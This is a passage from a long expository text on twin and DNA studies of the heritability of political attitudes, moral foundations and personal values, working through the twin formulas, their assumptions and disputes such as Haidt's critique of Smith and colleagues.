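Suppose identical twins correlate at 0.62 and fraternal twins at 0.42 in a survey of political attitudes. Then A is 2 × 0.20 = 0.40, C is 0.84 − 0.62 = 0.22, and E is 0.38.

A moderate heritability, such as an A of 0.40, allows only loose prediction. Knowing every additive genetic effect would remove 40 per cent of the variance, but the typical error is proportional to the square root of the variance, so it would fall by only about 23 per cent, to √0.60 or about 0.77 of its former size. If people typically differ from the average by 10 points on a conservatism scale, the observer's guesses would still typically miss by 7.7 points. Knowing all the effects of the shared home as well would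 reduce that to 6.2.

### Conservatism in Virginia and elsewhere

*Are Political Orientations Genetically Transmitted?* (Alford, Funk and Hibbing, 2005) applied these formulas to several thousand pairs of American twins, most of them from Virginia. The twins had filled in a version of the Wilson–Patterson inventory, marking whether they agreed, disagreed or were uncertain about short phrases such as "death penalty" or "school prayer". Alford and colleagues used only same-sex pairs. Identical twins are always the same sex, so including brother-sister pairs would have made fraternal twins look less alike if men and women differed politically.

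They analysed 28 items separately and also combined them into an index, giving each person a point for every conservative answer and taking one away for every liberal answer. Some of their results follow, with two further questions from the same survey. (They calculated the shares before rounding the correlations.)

| | rMZ | rDZ | A | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School prayer | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
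| Property tax | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| Pacifism | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.38 | −0.04 | 0.66 |
| Abortion | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Average of the 28 items | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Conservatism index | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Party affiliation | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Educational attainment | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.14 |

Identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins on all 28 items. The index has a higher A than any single item, probably because careless or passing answers to individual items cancel out in the sum. That would also explain why E falls from an average of 0.53 for single items to 0.35 for the index, and would mean that a good part of E for a single item is noise rather than the effect of experience. The index is based on 2,107 identical and 1,384 fraternal pairs, so sampling error alone could move its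 A by about 0.1 in either direction.

Genes also influenced whether people held opinions. Genetic differences (A) accounted for 36% of the variation in how many items a twin answered definitely, and shared environment (C) for only 2%.

The home mattered more than genes for four items: abortion, gay rights, unmarried couples living together, and "liberals". Three of these concern sex and family life. Even on the index as a whole, the home explained about a fifth of the variation, which sets political attitudes apart from personality. *Missing compared to what?* reports that Eaves and colleagues found "no trace of a shared environmental component" in twins' answers to four personality scales.

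Alford and colleagues compared twelve of the items with similar ones from an Australian twin study. The average A was almost the same, 0.32 in Virginia and 0.31 in Australia, but some items differed considerably. For "socialism", A was 0.35 in Virginia and 0.14 in Australia. They suggest that the word worked more like a party label in Australia. A was 0.32 for "immigration" in Virginia and 0.07 for "non-white immigration" in Australia.

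In 2014, Peter Hatemi, Robert Klemmensen and colleagues carried out a much larger comparison, pooling data on over 12,000 twin pairs from nine studies. According to ScienceNordic, the data came from Australia, Denmark, Hungary, Sweden and the United States and spanned four decades. Older studies had estimated that genes account for between 30 and 60 per cent of the variation in social and political attitudes. Across 19 measures of ideology, the group found genetic influence in every country and decade, except on one question that used the words "left–right".

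That exception makes sense if people learn the left–right scale itself. *It's the end of ideology as we know it* compares how attitudes cluster for environmental reasons with how they cluster for genetic ones. The environmental clusters matched the familiar liberal and conservative camps, but the genetic clusters combined liberal attitudes to sex and reproduction with conservative attitudes to punishment, defence and immigration. So genes may incline a person towards certain positions, while the person learns from the surrounding culture which positions belong together. Where people place themselves on a left–right scale would then mostly reflect this learned grouping.

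Heritability also seems to depend on how much people know about politics. *Genes, Ideology, and Sophistication* (2021) reports that in the Minnesota Twin Study, conservatism was 57 per cent heritable overall, but 74 per cent among the best-informed fifth of people and 29 per cent among the less informed half. It attributes the difference to being well informed, which gives genetic leanings more chance to develop into attitudes. But well-informed people probably also answer political questions more consistently, which would lower E and raise heritability even if genes had the same effect on everyone.

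### Ideology and party

Party affiliation shows nearly the reverse of the pattern for most attitudes. In Virginia, genes explained 14 per cent of the variation in party affiliation and the shared environment explained 41 per cent. None of the 28 items had a genetic share that low or a shared-environment share that high.

Alford and colleagues had expected this, because religion shows the same split. Genes affect how devout people are and how often they attend services, but hardly affect which denomination they belong to. The children of Methodists tend to be Methodists because their parents took them to a Methodist church. Parents can pass on a party in the same way, as a group the family belongs to.

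The inventory also listed "Republicans" and "Democrats" as phrases to agree or disagree with, so the twins were reacting to the parties instead of naming their own. On these items the shares were back in the usual range, with an A of 0.31 and a C of 0.17. Liking what a party stands for thus seems to depend on different things than calling oneself a member. *Heritability of Partisan Attachment* draws a further distinction, which party affiliation can hide, between the direction of an attachment and its strength. Two sisters could inherit a tendency toward strong partisanship and still learn from their parents which party to support.

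Older research on parents and children is consistent with this. In the 1960s the political scientists Kent Jennings and Richard Niemi were puzzled to find that children resembled their parents' political views about equally regardless of how close or strict the family was, or how often it talked about politics. More talk should have produced more resemblance if the children had learned the views at home, but it would matter less if much of the resemblance is genetic. Resemblance in party affiliation varied more with family life, as one would expect of something children learn at home.

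Discover draws a practical conclusion from the contrast: parents who adopt will probably pass on their party, but not necessarily their ideology.

A love of boats in the fishing port is more like party affiliation than conservatism, because it is an attachment to something particular in a person's surroundings.

### Adolescents and adults

If people keep learning what suits them, as the continuous-learning account holds, genetic influence on political attitudes should be small in childhood and grow with age. Early evidence suggested that it does grow, and rather suddenly. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* describes a study by Eaves and colleagues of twins aged 9 to 75. Differences in conservatism appeared to be environmental before the age of 20, but after that identical twins were clearly more alike than fraternal twins. In 2009 Hatemi and colleagues likewise found very little additive genetic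 variance in adolescents' liberalism or conservatism, and a substantial amount after the age of 21.

In 2020, Hufer and colleagues found a weaker version of the same result in German twins aged about 17 and 23. The genetic component was again larger in the young adults, and the *passive gene–environment correlation* was smaller. This correlation arises because parents give their children both genes and a home. For instance, authoritarian parents may pass on genes that incline a child towards authoritarian views and also run a household that teaches those views.

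In *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, Kandler, Instinske and Bell (2025) set out to confirm both trends with predictions registered in advance. They used answers from twins in 1,440 German families, in age groups averaging 15, 21 and 27 years, and from 435 of the twins' siblings and 2,016 of their parents. Right-wing authoritarianism is a preference for order, obedience and established convention. Social dominance orientation is a preference for hierarchy among groups, with one's own group on top.

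Including other relatives let Kandler and colleagues divide C further. Anything parents pass on should make all their children resemble them, while influences that only twins share, such as being in the same school year or having the same friends, should make twins more alike than ordinary siblings. The classical formulas cannot separate these influences because they use only data from twins.

Neither prediction came true. The genetic share did not differ significantly between the age groups for either attitude. Passive gene–environment correlation was negligible for social dominance and roughly constant across the age groups for authoritarianism. The influence of the twin-specific environment did grow. For authoritarianism, it was unimportant at 15 but significant in the adult groups, and it accounted for the wider spread of views among the older twins.

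Kandler and colleagues suggest that twins start to discuss politics with each other and with shared friends around voting age. Closeness in age does not seem to explain the result, because the twins' other siblings were on average not much older or younger than the twins, and no comparable influence appeared for them.

This fits poorly with the view that the influence of the environment shared in youth shrinks steadily. It is easier to explain if people go on learning, since a friend met at 20 can teach as much as a parent did. *Genetic and environmental influences on the stability of political attitudes* (2024) attributes changes in people's ideology over time to the environment. Only the shared environment contributed to changes in social ideology, while both the shared and nonshared environments contributed to changes in economic ideology.

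The German result does not overturn the earlier ones. The study measured each attitude with only four questions, and people's answers to them were only loosely consistent, with a reliability of 0.59 for authoritarianism and 0.50 for social dominance, where 1 is perfect. The age groups were also made up of different people, so some of the differences between them could come from growing up ten years earlier. The genetic share for social dominance did tend to rise with age, but the rise was not statistically significant. There may be a modest rise that 1,440 families are too few to detect. Still, the pattern of almost no genetic influence before 20, followed by a jump, now looks less like a general rule about political attitudes.

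### What the formulas assume

The twin formulas are simple because they assume a great deal. Most of the debate is about three of these assumptions, and we can check which way each would bias the result if it were wrong.

#### Equal environments

The formulas assume that, genes aside, the surroundings of identical twins make them no more alike than those of fraternal twins do. But parents might dress identical twins in the same clothes, and teachers might confuse them, giving them more similar experiences. If this makes their politics more alike, it raises rMZ but not rDZ, and the formula counts this environmental effect as genetic, at twice its actual size.

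Alford and colleagues reply that parents often misjudge which kind of twins they have. Among pairs whose parents believed them to be identical, the twins who were identical still resembled each other more than the fraternal twins did. This is good evidence against an effect of parents' beliefs. It is weaker evidence against an effect of how teachers and strangers respond to two people who look the same, because fraternal twins look less alike whatever their parents think.

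Alford and colleagues also cite a study of how often adult twins see each other. Twins in closer contact were, if anything, slightly less alike in their conservatism and other attitudes, so frequent contact probably doesn't explain why identical twins are similar. This finding is hard to reconcile with Kandler and colleagues' suggestion that adult twins influence each other's politics, unless the influence comes mainly through shared friends. Alford and colleagues consider studies of twins raised apart the strongest reply to such objections.

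They also argue from their own data that if the method inflated heritability, the estimate for party affiliation should not have been so low. This supports their case but doesn't settle it, because similar treatment could affect some attitudes more than others. The party result does suggest how large the problem might be. If the entire 0.14 for party were an artefact, and an equally large artefact affected the conservatism index, the index would still have an A of 0.29.

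Similar treatment that twins provoke through their similar temperaments does not count against the method, because heritability includes such indirect effects of genes.

#### Like-minded parents

The figure of one half for fraternal twins holds only if their parents' genes that influence the trait are uncorrelated. If conservatives marry conservatives, both parents will tend to carry genes with similar effects on the trait, and their fraternal twins will be more alike genetically than the formula assumes. Similarity between parents therefore raises rDZ but not rMZ, because identical twins already share all their genes. This makes the estimate of A too low and the estimate of C too high.

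The attitudes of husbands and wives in the Virginia study had an average correlation of 0.41 across items, ranging from 0.26 for censorship to 0.64 for school prayer. People seem to choose partners who already agree with them. *Dyadic Dynamic in Generalized Political Attitudes* supports this explanation, because the partners it studied were already similar at the start of their relationships and did not become more so. If couples had instead persuaded each other after marrying, their similarity would have no genetic consequences.

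Alford and colleagues tried to correct for this by removing the effect of how far the twins' parents agreed. The correlation for identical twins hardly moved, from 0.65 to 0.64, while that for fraternal twins fell from 0.43 to 0.37. A rose by 0.10 to 0.53, and C fell to 0.11. From these figures, they concluded that genes account for about half of the variance in ideology. But they had full answers from both parents for only 173 identical and 131 fraternal pairs. With so few pairs, the standard error of A is around 0.18, so chance could easily produce a rise of this size. The size of the bias therefore remains uncertain, although its direction follows from the algebra.

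Researchers who include other relatives also tend to get higher estimates. Eaves and colleagues included the wider families in the same Virginia study and estimated the heritability of conservatism at 0.65 for men and 0.45 for women, according to *Genes, Culture and Conservatism*.

#### Genes that act in combination

The formulas also assume that genetic effects add up, but some may not. For example, one variant might make a difference only in people who also carry a particular second variant. Identical twins share every such combination, but fraternal twins share far fewer than half. The expected overlap for fraternal twins is a quarter for combinations of the two copies of a single gene (dominance) and close to zero for combinations spread across many genes.

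Non-additive effects therefore widen the gap between the two kinds of twin. They make the estimate of A too large and that of C too small, sometimes below zero, which is impossible for a real share of variance. The −0.04 for pacifism in Virginia could be a sign of this, though it is well within sampling error. In Germany, Kandler and colleagues found both additive and non-additive genetic effects on authoritarianism, but only additive effects on social dominance. They could not separate additive from non-additive effects precisely, and could estimate them only by assuming that siblings share no special environment.

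#### One pair of correlations, several explanations

The invented survey shows how much the assumptions matter. Its two correlations, 0.62 and 0.42, fit each of these cases exactly:

| What is true | Additive genetic share | Other genetic share | Shared environment | Extra likeness from similar treatment of identical twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | 0.40 | 0 | 0.22 | 0 |
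| Identical twins have more similar surroundings | 0.30 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Parents' relevant genes correlate at 0.2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Some effects need combinations of many genes | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0 |

Only E stays constant throughout, at 0.38, because it depends solely on how far the correlation between identical twins falls below 1. The total genetic share ranges from 0.30 to 0.50. In practice, several assumptions probably fail at once, and some of the resulting errors cancel because they are in opposite directions.

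E also includes measurement error. In an earlier German study, Kandler and colleagues combined people's own answers with those of acquaintances and removed the estimated error. The corrected correlations for authoritarianism were 0.88 for identical twins and 0.60 for fraternal twins, which would give an E of only 0.12 by the classical formulas. For social dominance, the correlations were 0.66 and 0.62, which would give an E of 0.34 and an A of only 0.08. In the larger 2025 study, by contrast, the total genetic shares of the two attitudes did not differ substantially.

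Passive gene–environment correlation made up about 17 per cent of the error-free variance in authoritarianism in the 2025 study. It affects identical and fraternal twins equally, so the classical formulas count it as shared environment (C), although it requires both genetic differences and differences between homes.

### Estimates from DNA

Twin studies infer how much DNA two people share from whether they are identical or fraternal twins. Researchers can now measure this directly, even in unrelated people. Some pairs of strangers share slightly more of their common genetic variants than others. If the pairs who share more also hold more similar views, the strength of that relationship gives an estimate of heritability. This estimate doesn't depend on the equal-environments assumption, because the people compared did not grow up together, but it does assume that strangers with more similar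 DNA have not also had more similar surroundings.

Benjamin, Cesarini and colleagues (2012), in *The genetic architecture of economic and political preferences*, used this method on 2,368 members of the Swedish Twin Registry, taking only one twin from each pair. They estimated the heritability of five political attitudes: 0.35 for foreign policy, 0.34 for economic policy, 0.20 for immigration and crime, and zero for environmentalism and feminism. The average was about 0.18, compared with around 0.40 from ordinary twin comparisons in the same registry.

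The individual figures are very uncertain, each with a standard error of about 0.15. For economic policy, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.64. The method cannot return a negative number and reports a low, noisy value as zero, so the zeros for environmentalism and feminism don't show that genes have no influence on them. The results do support a rough statement about the whole set. Benjamin and colleagues calculated that if the true heritabilities were half the twin figures, about three of the nine political and economic preferences they studied should have reached statistical significance, and three did.

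Finding the genes responsible has proved much harder. Benjamin and colleagues found no single variant that passed the usual significance threshold, and Hatemi and colleagues found none in 2014 when they combined samples from Australia and Sweden. Benjamin and colleagues also built a predictor from more than 100,000 variants using nine-tenths of their sample and tested it on the remaining tenth. For most traits, it explained well under 0.1 per cent of the variation. Perfect knowledge of genetic effects might reduce the typical error in guessing someone's politics by 23 per cent, but this predictor would have reduced it by less than 0.1 per cent.

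The reason, Ahlskog explains in *It Matters What and Where We Measure*, is that complex behavioural traits depend on thousands or millions of genetic variants, each with an effect so small that only very large samples can detect it. Personality research now has samples this large. *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality* (2026) combines data from 46 groups of participants, with between 611,037 and 1.14 million people for each trait. The Swedish estimates for political attitudes use data from only a few thousand people.

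#### Why DNA gives lower figures than twins

Benjamin and colleagues consider several explanations for the gap. Their genetic chips recorded common variants, and the rarer ones they missed might account for the rest, in which case the twin figures could be about right. The twin figures could also be too high, because identical twins have more similar surroundings than fraternal twins do or because some genetic effects are non-additive. The DNA method would miss effects that depend on whole combinations of variants, since strangers almost never share them.

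In *Heritability*, Byrnes attributes the gap for height mostly to the limits of present genetic studies, such as missing rare variants. He attributes the much larger gap for adult personality mostly to non-additive effects. If genes influence politics largely through personality, as Alford and colleagues supposed, non-additive effects might also explain most of the gap for political attitudes. The German evidence of non-additive effects on authoritarianism supports this, but the absence of such effects on social dominance does not.

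The same genes may also push people in different directions depending on where they grew up. *Class background influences whether genetic predisposition for intelligence drives you left or* (Petrova, 2026) describes a case of this found by Rafael Ahlskog, a political scientist at Uppsala University. Ahlskog studied Swedish fraternal twins born between 1943 and 1958. He compared each twin's polygenic score for cognitive performance with the twin's answers to twelve questions about taxes, welfare and regulation. Because chance decides which twin gets which genetic variants, a link between the difference in scores and the difference in views is probably causal.

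Across the whole sample, the score had no effect on economic views. But in poorer families the twin with the higher score tended to be further left than the other, while in affluent families that twin tended to be further right. The pattern remained after Ahlskog adjusted for the twins' own education and income as adults. He had predicted it, theorizing that cognitive ability helps people work out which policies benefit the class they grew up in. On social questions such as immigration and criminal justice, where class gives people less of a financial stake, a higher score went with less conservative views regardless of family background.

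If Ahlskog is right, these genes influence economic values by affecting how well people reason about their interests, and the result can be explained without any difference in what they find rewarding. The result may depend on the setting, since these twins grew up while Sweden was building its welfare state and class dominated its politics.

Such an effect can raise heritability estimates from twin studies without raising those from DNA studies. In an extreme case, a genetic score would push everyone from an affluent home to the right and everyone from a poor home equally far to the left, and nothing else would affect their views. Identical twins have the same score and the same home, so their views would correlate at 1. Fraternal twins have the same home but scores that correlate at 0.5, so their views would also correlate at 0.5. The formula would then give an A of 1. If the two kinds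 of home are equally common, strangers with similar scores are as likely to come from opposite kinds of home as from the same kind. Similar DNA would therefore not go with similar views, and the DNA method would give a heritability of zero. Real effects of this sort are far weaker, and the one Ahlskog found could explain only a small part of the gap, but many of them together could explain more.

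## Moral concerns and personal values in twins

A person's opinion on property tax depends on what they care about, but also on their income, friends and beliefs about how taxes work. Psychologists have therefore asked twins what they consider wrong and what they want from life. These questionnaires measure final values more directly than questions about policy do, though they still rely on self-reports.

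### Two questionnaires

The *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* is based on a theory, developed by the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others, that moral judgement grows out of five innate concerns. These are care (avoiding harm to others), fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity, which covers decency and religious norms. The standard version has 30 items, six for each concern. In half of them, the *relevance* items, people rate how much a consideration, such as whether someone was harmed, matters when they decide what is right. In the other half, the *judgement* items, they rate how far they agree with a moral statement. Researchers call care and fairness *individualising* concerns, because they protect individuals, and the other three *binding* concerns, because they hold groups together.

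The second questionnaire is based on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who identified ten *personal values*, meaning abstract goals that guide behaviour. They form a circle in which neighbouring values are compatible and opposite ones conflict. One axis of the circle runs from self-transcendence (caring about other people's welfare) to self-enhancement (power and achievement). The other runs from openness to change (independence and excitement) to conservation (security, conformity and tradition). Researchers usually score each value relative to the person's other values, so the scores show that person's priorities.

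### The first twin study of moral foundations

In *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations* (2017), Kevin Smith, John Alford, John Hibbing and colleagues reported the first twin test of Haidt's theory. They reasoned that if the five concerns are innate and underlie people's politics, the concerns should be heritable, stay fairly stable over time, and change before a person's politics change. They surveyed Australian twins around 2008 and again about two years later. The twins' moral scores changed considerably between the two surveys, and these changes hardly predicted changes in their political attitudes. The researchers also found little evidence that the scores were heritable.

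Smith had set out to show the opposite, according to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Study shakes foundation of morals’ role in political ideology*. "We drove ourselves bonkers looking at the data," Smith said.

An early draft contained the stronger inference that people may not be born with moral value systems at all. Low heritability can't show that, because an innate concern that everyone shared would have little heritability, just as having two arms does.

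### Haidt's objection

Haidt had reviewed that draft for another journal in 2014, and he published the review in 2016 as *Are moral foundations heritable?* He praised the design but argued that the first survey had barely measured moral foundations. It used only two items per concern, all in the relevance format. Haidt's group had dropped three of the ten items from the standard questionnaire because they did not improve its reliability. The second survey used a better 20-item version.

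*Reliability* is the share of the variance in a score that reflects real differences between people rather than noise. Haidt estimated it from how strongly the items for each concern correlated with one another, using answers from 28,596 people who completed a longer version. The average was 0.74 with six items per concern, 0.71 with four, and 0.53 with the two that Smith's group used. The average correlation with political ideology fell from 0.45 with six items to 0.29 with two.

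Smith's group had checked their two-item scores against four-item scores in another sample and found correlations between 0.73 and 0.88. But the four items included the same two, so some agreement was guaranteed. To see how much, Haidt filled four columns with random digits and found a correlation of 0.74 between the average of two columns and the average of all four.

Haidt also objected to the relevance format. Some people rate nearly every consideration as highly relevant and others use the whole scale, so a high score on care might partly reflect a habit of giving high ratings. *Measuring Morality* (Wormley, Scott and colleagues, 2023) later supported this point with data from 464,229 people. Their statistical model of the questionnaire fitted the answers much better when they treated relevance and judgment items as different kinds.

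### How noise hides heritability

We can work out how much an unreliable questionnaire lowers heritability. Suppose each twin's score is the sum of a real level of concern and random noise. One twin's noise has nothing to do with the other's, so it adds to the variance of the scores without making the twins any more alike. Both twin correlations therefore shrink in proportion to the reliability:

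observed correlation = reliability × true correlation

The formula for A doubles the difference between the two correlations, so A shrinks in the same proportion:

observed heritability = reliability × true heritability

At a reliability of 0.6, a true heritability of 0.50 appears as 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.30. The lost variance all reappears in E, the non-shared environment. An invented case with a small effect of the shared home shows this:

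| | rMZ | rDZ | A | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect measurement | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Reliability of 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.64 |

Noise also makes a real effect harder to detect. In this example, researchers using the noisy questionnaire would need about four times as many twins to be equally sure that A is above zero.

Measurement error also lowers estimates of stability. If two surveys have reliabilities of 0.53 and 0.71, even a trait that never changed would show a correlation of only about 0.61 between them, the square root of 0.53 × 0.71. Haidt compared the study to judging whether a mountain had changed from two drawings an eight-year-old made two years apart.

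So Haidt was right that the study could not show that moral concerns are unstable or lack genetic influence. But measurement noise can't fully explain the results. At a reliability of 0.53, a true heritability of 0.50 should still appear as about 0.27, or about 0.35 with the more reliable second questionnaire.

Smith and his co-author Peter Hatemi later tried to get the highest heritability estimates they could from their data. They ignored the division into five concerns and discarded every item on which fraternal twins were at least as alike as identical twins, which guarantees some heritability (Smith and Hatemi, 2020, in a note to *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?*). They still found at most 0.12 to 0.14 with the 10-item version and 0.23 to 0.24 with the 20-item version, and models with no genetic influence fitted the data just as well.

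Dividing these figures by Haidt's reliabilities gives about 0.25 and 0.33. These corrections are probably too large, because combining more items should already have reduced the random noise. But combining relevance items doesn't remove the effect of a habit of giving high ratings, so the combined scores may have reliably measured that habit as well as moral concerns.

### Later estimates

Christian Kandler, whose group also ran the German study of authoritarianism, tested the five concerns in 102 identical and 171 fraternal pairs. The researchers estimated each concern from what its items had in common, which removes random noise. In percentages of the remaining variance, they found:

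| Concern | Genetic | Shared environment | Non-shared environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 76 | 3 | 21 |
| Fairness | 44 | 6 | 50 |
| Loyalty | 12 | 26 | 62 |
| Authority | 0 | 33 | 67 |
| Purity | 22 | 33 | 45 |

(The shared figures for care and fairness, and the genetic figures for loyalty and authority, are what the published percentages leave over.)

After correction for noise, heritability in Germany was high for care and moderate for fairness, but low or absent for loyalty and authority. This suggests that noise was not the only reason for the low Australian figures, because if it were, correcting for it should have raised the heritability of all five concerns. The individual German figures are imprecise, however. With so few pairs, the simple twin formulas would give each heritability estimate a standard error of about 0.15 to 0.2, even without the uncertainty of the noise correction.

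Zakharin and Bates (2022) combined two twin studies with a total of 2,020 participants. They assumed that a few broad factors lie behind the five concerns and estimated each factor from what several scales had in common, so the factors, too, should be nearly free of random noise. The individualising factor was 49 per cent heritable and the binding factor 66 per cent. They also had to include a general factor for how much people cared about all the concerns at once, which was 40 per cent heritable.

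The binding figure of 66 per cent applies only to what loyalty, authority and purity share, so it can't be compared directly with the German results it seems to contradict. If that shared part made up half of the variation in authority, for example, it would give authority a heritability of about 33 per cent. A true value of 33 per cent is within two standard errors of the German estimate of zero, so chance could explain this part of the disagreement. The two studies do differ on why the three concerns go together, since the German team traced most of the shared-environment effects on them to a common factor.

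Other evidence makes it plausible that the home affects respect for authority. Kandler and colleagues (2025) found that parents pass on right-wing authoritarianism to their children through the environment as well as through genes, but found no appreciable environmental effect of this kind for social dominance.

Some of the general factor's 40 per cent heritability could reflect how people fill in questionnaires rather than how much they care about morality. If some people rate everything as highly relevant, their answers would produce a general factor even if they care no more about morality than others do.

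Zakharin and Bates found only partial support for the idea that the five concerns are genetically distinct. In their summary, they list genetic influences specific to care, fairness and purity, but in their discussion they count three of the five specific effects as non-significant. They suggest that people may acquire the distinction between, say, authority and loyalty entirely through learning. They consider it equally plausible that short questionnaires and a limited sample kept them from detecting genetic differences.

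The later studies make it hard to argue that genes have no effect on moral concerns, at least on care and the broad individualising factor. They don't settle how heritable loyalty and authority are, or whether genes affect five separate concerns. The questionnaire is part of the problem. Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, found that existing models of its structure fitted the answers poorly. According to PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures*, Mohammad Atari and colleagues have since revised the questionnaire, partly in response to criticism of its measurement. Having a large group of twins answer the revised version twice would test these questions much better than further analysis of the old surveys.

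It is also uncertain whether moral concerns come before politics. *Ideology Justifies Morality* (Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith, 2019) argues that people's political beliefs predict their moral foundations. If people partly adjust their stated concerns to fit their politics, some of the heritability of those concerns would come from genes that affect politics through something other than moral concerns.

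### Moral dilemmas and utilitarian judgement

Smith and Hatemi also tested twins' moral judgement with dilemmas. In a typical dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes one person in front of it. According to *dual process theory*, a quick emotional reaction inclines people against pushing, while slower reasoning about the number of lives saved inclines them towards it. Smith and Hatemi found consistent and significant heritability in the twins' answers. This makes it less likely that they had found little heritability in moral foundations merely because their general approach was bad at detecting it.

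Timothy Bates, who co-authored the moral foundations study, examined a similar question using the Brisbane Adolescent Twin Study in *Genetic origins of Utilitarian versus Kantian moral philosophy*. Utilitarians judge actions by how much well-being they produce overall, while Kantians hold that some duties apply whatever the consequences. Kara-Yakoubian (2025) reports in *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking* that 439 identical and 627 fraternal twins completed the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, whose nine statements measure impartial beneficence and instrumental harm. *Impartial beneficence* is a commitment to everyone's well-being equally, and one of its statements condemns keeping money one doesn't need when it could help others a great deal. *Instrumental harm* is a willingness to hurt some people for the greater good, for example by torturing an innocent person to prevent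 a bombing.

The overall utilitarian score was 52 per cent heritable, and growing up in the same home had little effect. Of the score's two parts, impartial beneficence was 58 per cent heritable and instrumental harm 42 per cent. The two parts were largely genetically independent, so a person whose genes favour helping strangers isn't especially likely to accept harming people for good ends.

This finding suggests that people don't inherit utilitarianism as a philosophical position. Concern for strangers and tolerance of harm contribute separately, and whether someone combines them into a theory depends on other things. Earlier research using the same scale found that people with more empathic concern tend to score higher on impartial beneficence and lower on instrumental harm. Genes that affect how strongly a person reacts to others' suffering could therefore influence both scores without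 encoding any moral philosophy. This reaction might involve innate reward circuitry, but a twin study can't show whether it does.

Answers to dilemmas may also be a poor guide to what people would do. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) gave people what seemed to be a real choice between letting five mice receive an electric shock and pressing a button to shock a different mouse instead. No mouse was shocked. Participants' answers to hypothetical dilemmas did not predict what they chose. Choices in new situations reveal final values, so the heritability of answers to dilemmas might differ from the heritability of the values themselves.

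### Personal values

Research on Schwartz's values is less disputed. Twito and Knafo-Noam (2020), in *Beyond culture and the family*, reviewed all the published twin studies of human values. For most values in most studies, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins. The significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5 to 85.7 per cent. The shared home generally had weaker effects, and the non-shared environment affected every value.

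This range covers only statistically significant estimates. In small studies, only large estimates reach significance, so leaving out the rest removes mostly low estimates and makes values look more consistently heritable than they are. An earlier summary by Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam (2015), in *Values in Middle Childhood*, gives a lower range of 11 to 68 per cent, except for achievement values in one adult study.

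Uzefovsky and colleagues also tested children just starting school, the youngest group anyone had studied in this way. They asked 62 identical and 112 fraternal pairs of seven-year-olds in Israel to sort 20 cartoons by how important the goals in them were. Each cartoon showed the same character doing something, such as helping others. A child could put only two cartoons in the top category and had to put two in the bottom one. This prevented children from rating everything highly, which is one of the problems with the moral relevance items.

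Genetic differences explained 47 per cent of the variation in self-enhancement, 31 per cent in conservation and 29 per cent in self-transcendence, and the non-shared environment explained the rest. For openness to change, the genetic share was zero and the shared environment explained 19 per cent. By the simple twin formulas, however, the standard error of each genetic share is nearly 30 percentage points in a sample this small. The zero could easily be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that children learn independence and adventurousness at home while inheriting their other priorities.

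The children's priorities also varied with their families' religiosity, in broadly the same way as adults' priorities vary with their own religiosity. Seven-year-olds don't choose how religious their family is, so either religious homes influence children's values or religious parents pass on genes that do.

#### Values in parents and children

Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016) could examine these two possibilities in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations* because they also questioned the parents. They studied 399 German twin pairs aged 7 to 11, 388 mothers and 249 fathers. Participants read short descriptions of people, such as someone who is always looking for adventures, and rated how similar they were to each person. To remove any habit of giving high or low answers, the researchers subtracted each participant's average rating from their individual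 ratings. They then compared eight of Schwartz's values across family members.

Identical twins were generally more alike than fraternal twins or than parents and children, who share about as many genes as fraternal twins do. Parents and children resembled each other mainly because of shared genes, and there was no evidence that parents influenced their children's values beyond that. The largest source of variation was the non-shared environment. However, the reliability of the children's scores averaged 0.71, so about 29 per cent of their variance was random noise, which counts as non-shared environment. Children's individual experiences therefore matter less than the raw figures suggest.

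Shared genes could make children in the fishing port resemble their parents in how much they value achievement, and the children could still learn from people outside the home that achievement there means handling a boat well.

Religious values depend more on the home than most other values do. Uzefovsky and colleagues describe a study by Button and colleagues that followed the same people from adolescence into young adulthood. The heritability of their religious values rose from 29 to 41 per cent, while the influence of the shared environment fell only slightly, from 44 to 37 per cent. Under the continuous-learning account, we would expect a larger decline. Perhaps many of these young adults remained in religious communities that kept rewarding the same values.

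### Broad leanings and particular commitments

These studies measure broad traits, such as how much people care about harm or how highly they rank security. A heritability of 50 per cent for such a trait doesn't mean that people inherit half of their moral beliefs. Two people who score equally high on concern about harm could disagree about abortion, one wanting to protect the fetus and the other the pregnant woman.

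Some narrower moral views are heritable too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Sex, Drugs, and Genes* describes a twin study in which people's moral views of recreational drugs and their openness to sex without commitment were each about 50 per cent heritable. Genes explained about three-quarters of the link between the two. This suggests that much of the genetic influence comes from a broader leaning that affects both views, since it seems unlikely that genes encode a separate opinion on each.

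Even an exact score for impartial beneficence doesn't show whether a person gives money to a malaria charity, volunteers at a local hospital or does neither. A high score for loyalty also doesn't show which country, church or football club a person is loyal to. These attachments probably depend heavily on where and with whom the person grew up, as party affiliation does.

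## Adopted children and twins raised apart

Children who grow up with their birth parents get their genes and their home from the same two people. If a child shares the parents' religion or politics, the resemblance alone can't show whether genes or home was responsible. Adoption separates the two influences, because the genes come from one couple and the home from another.

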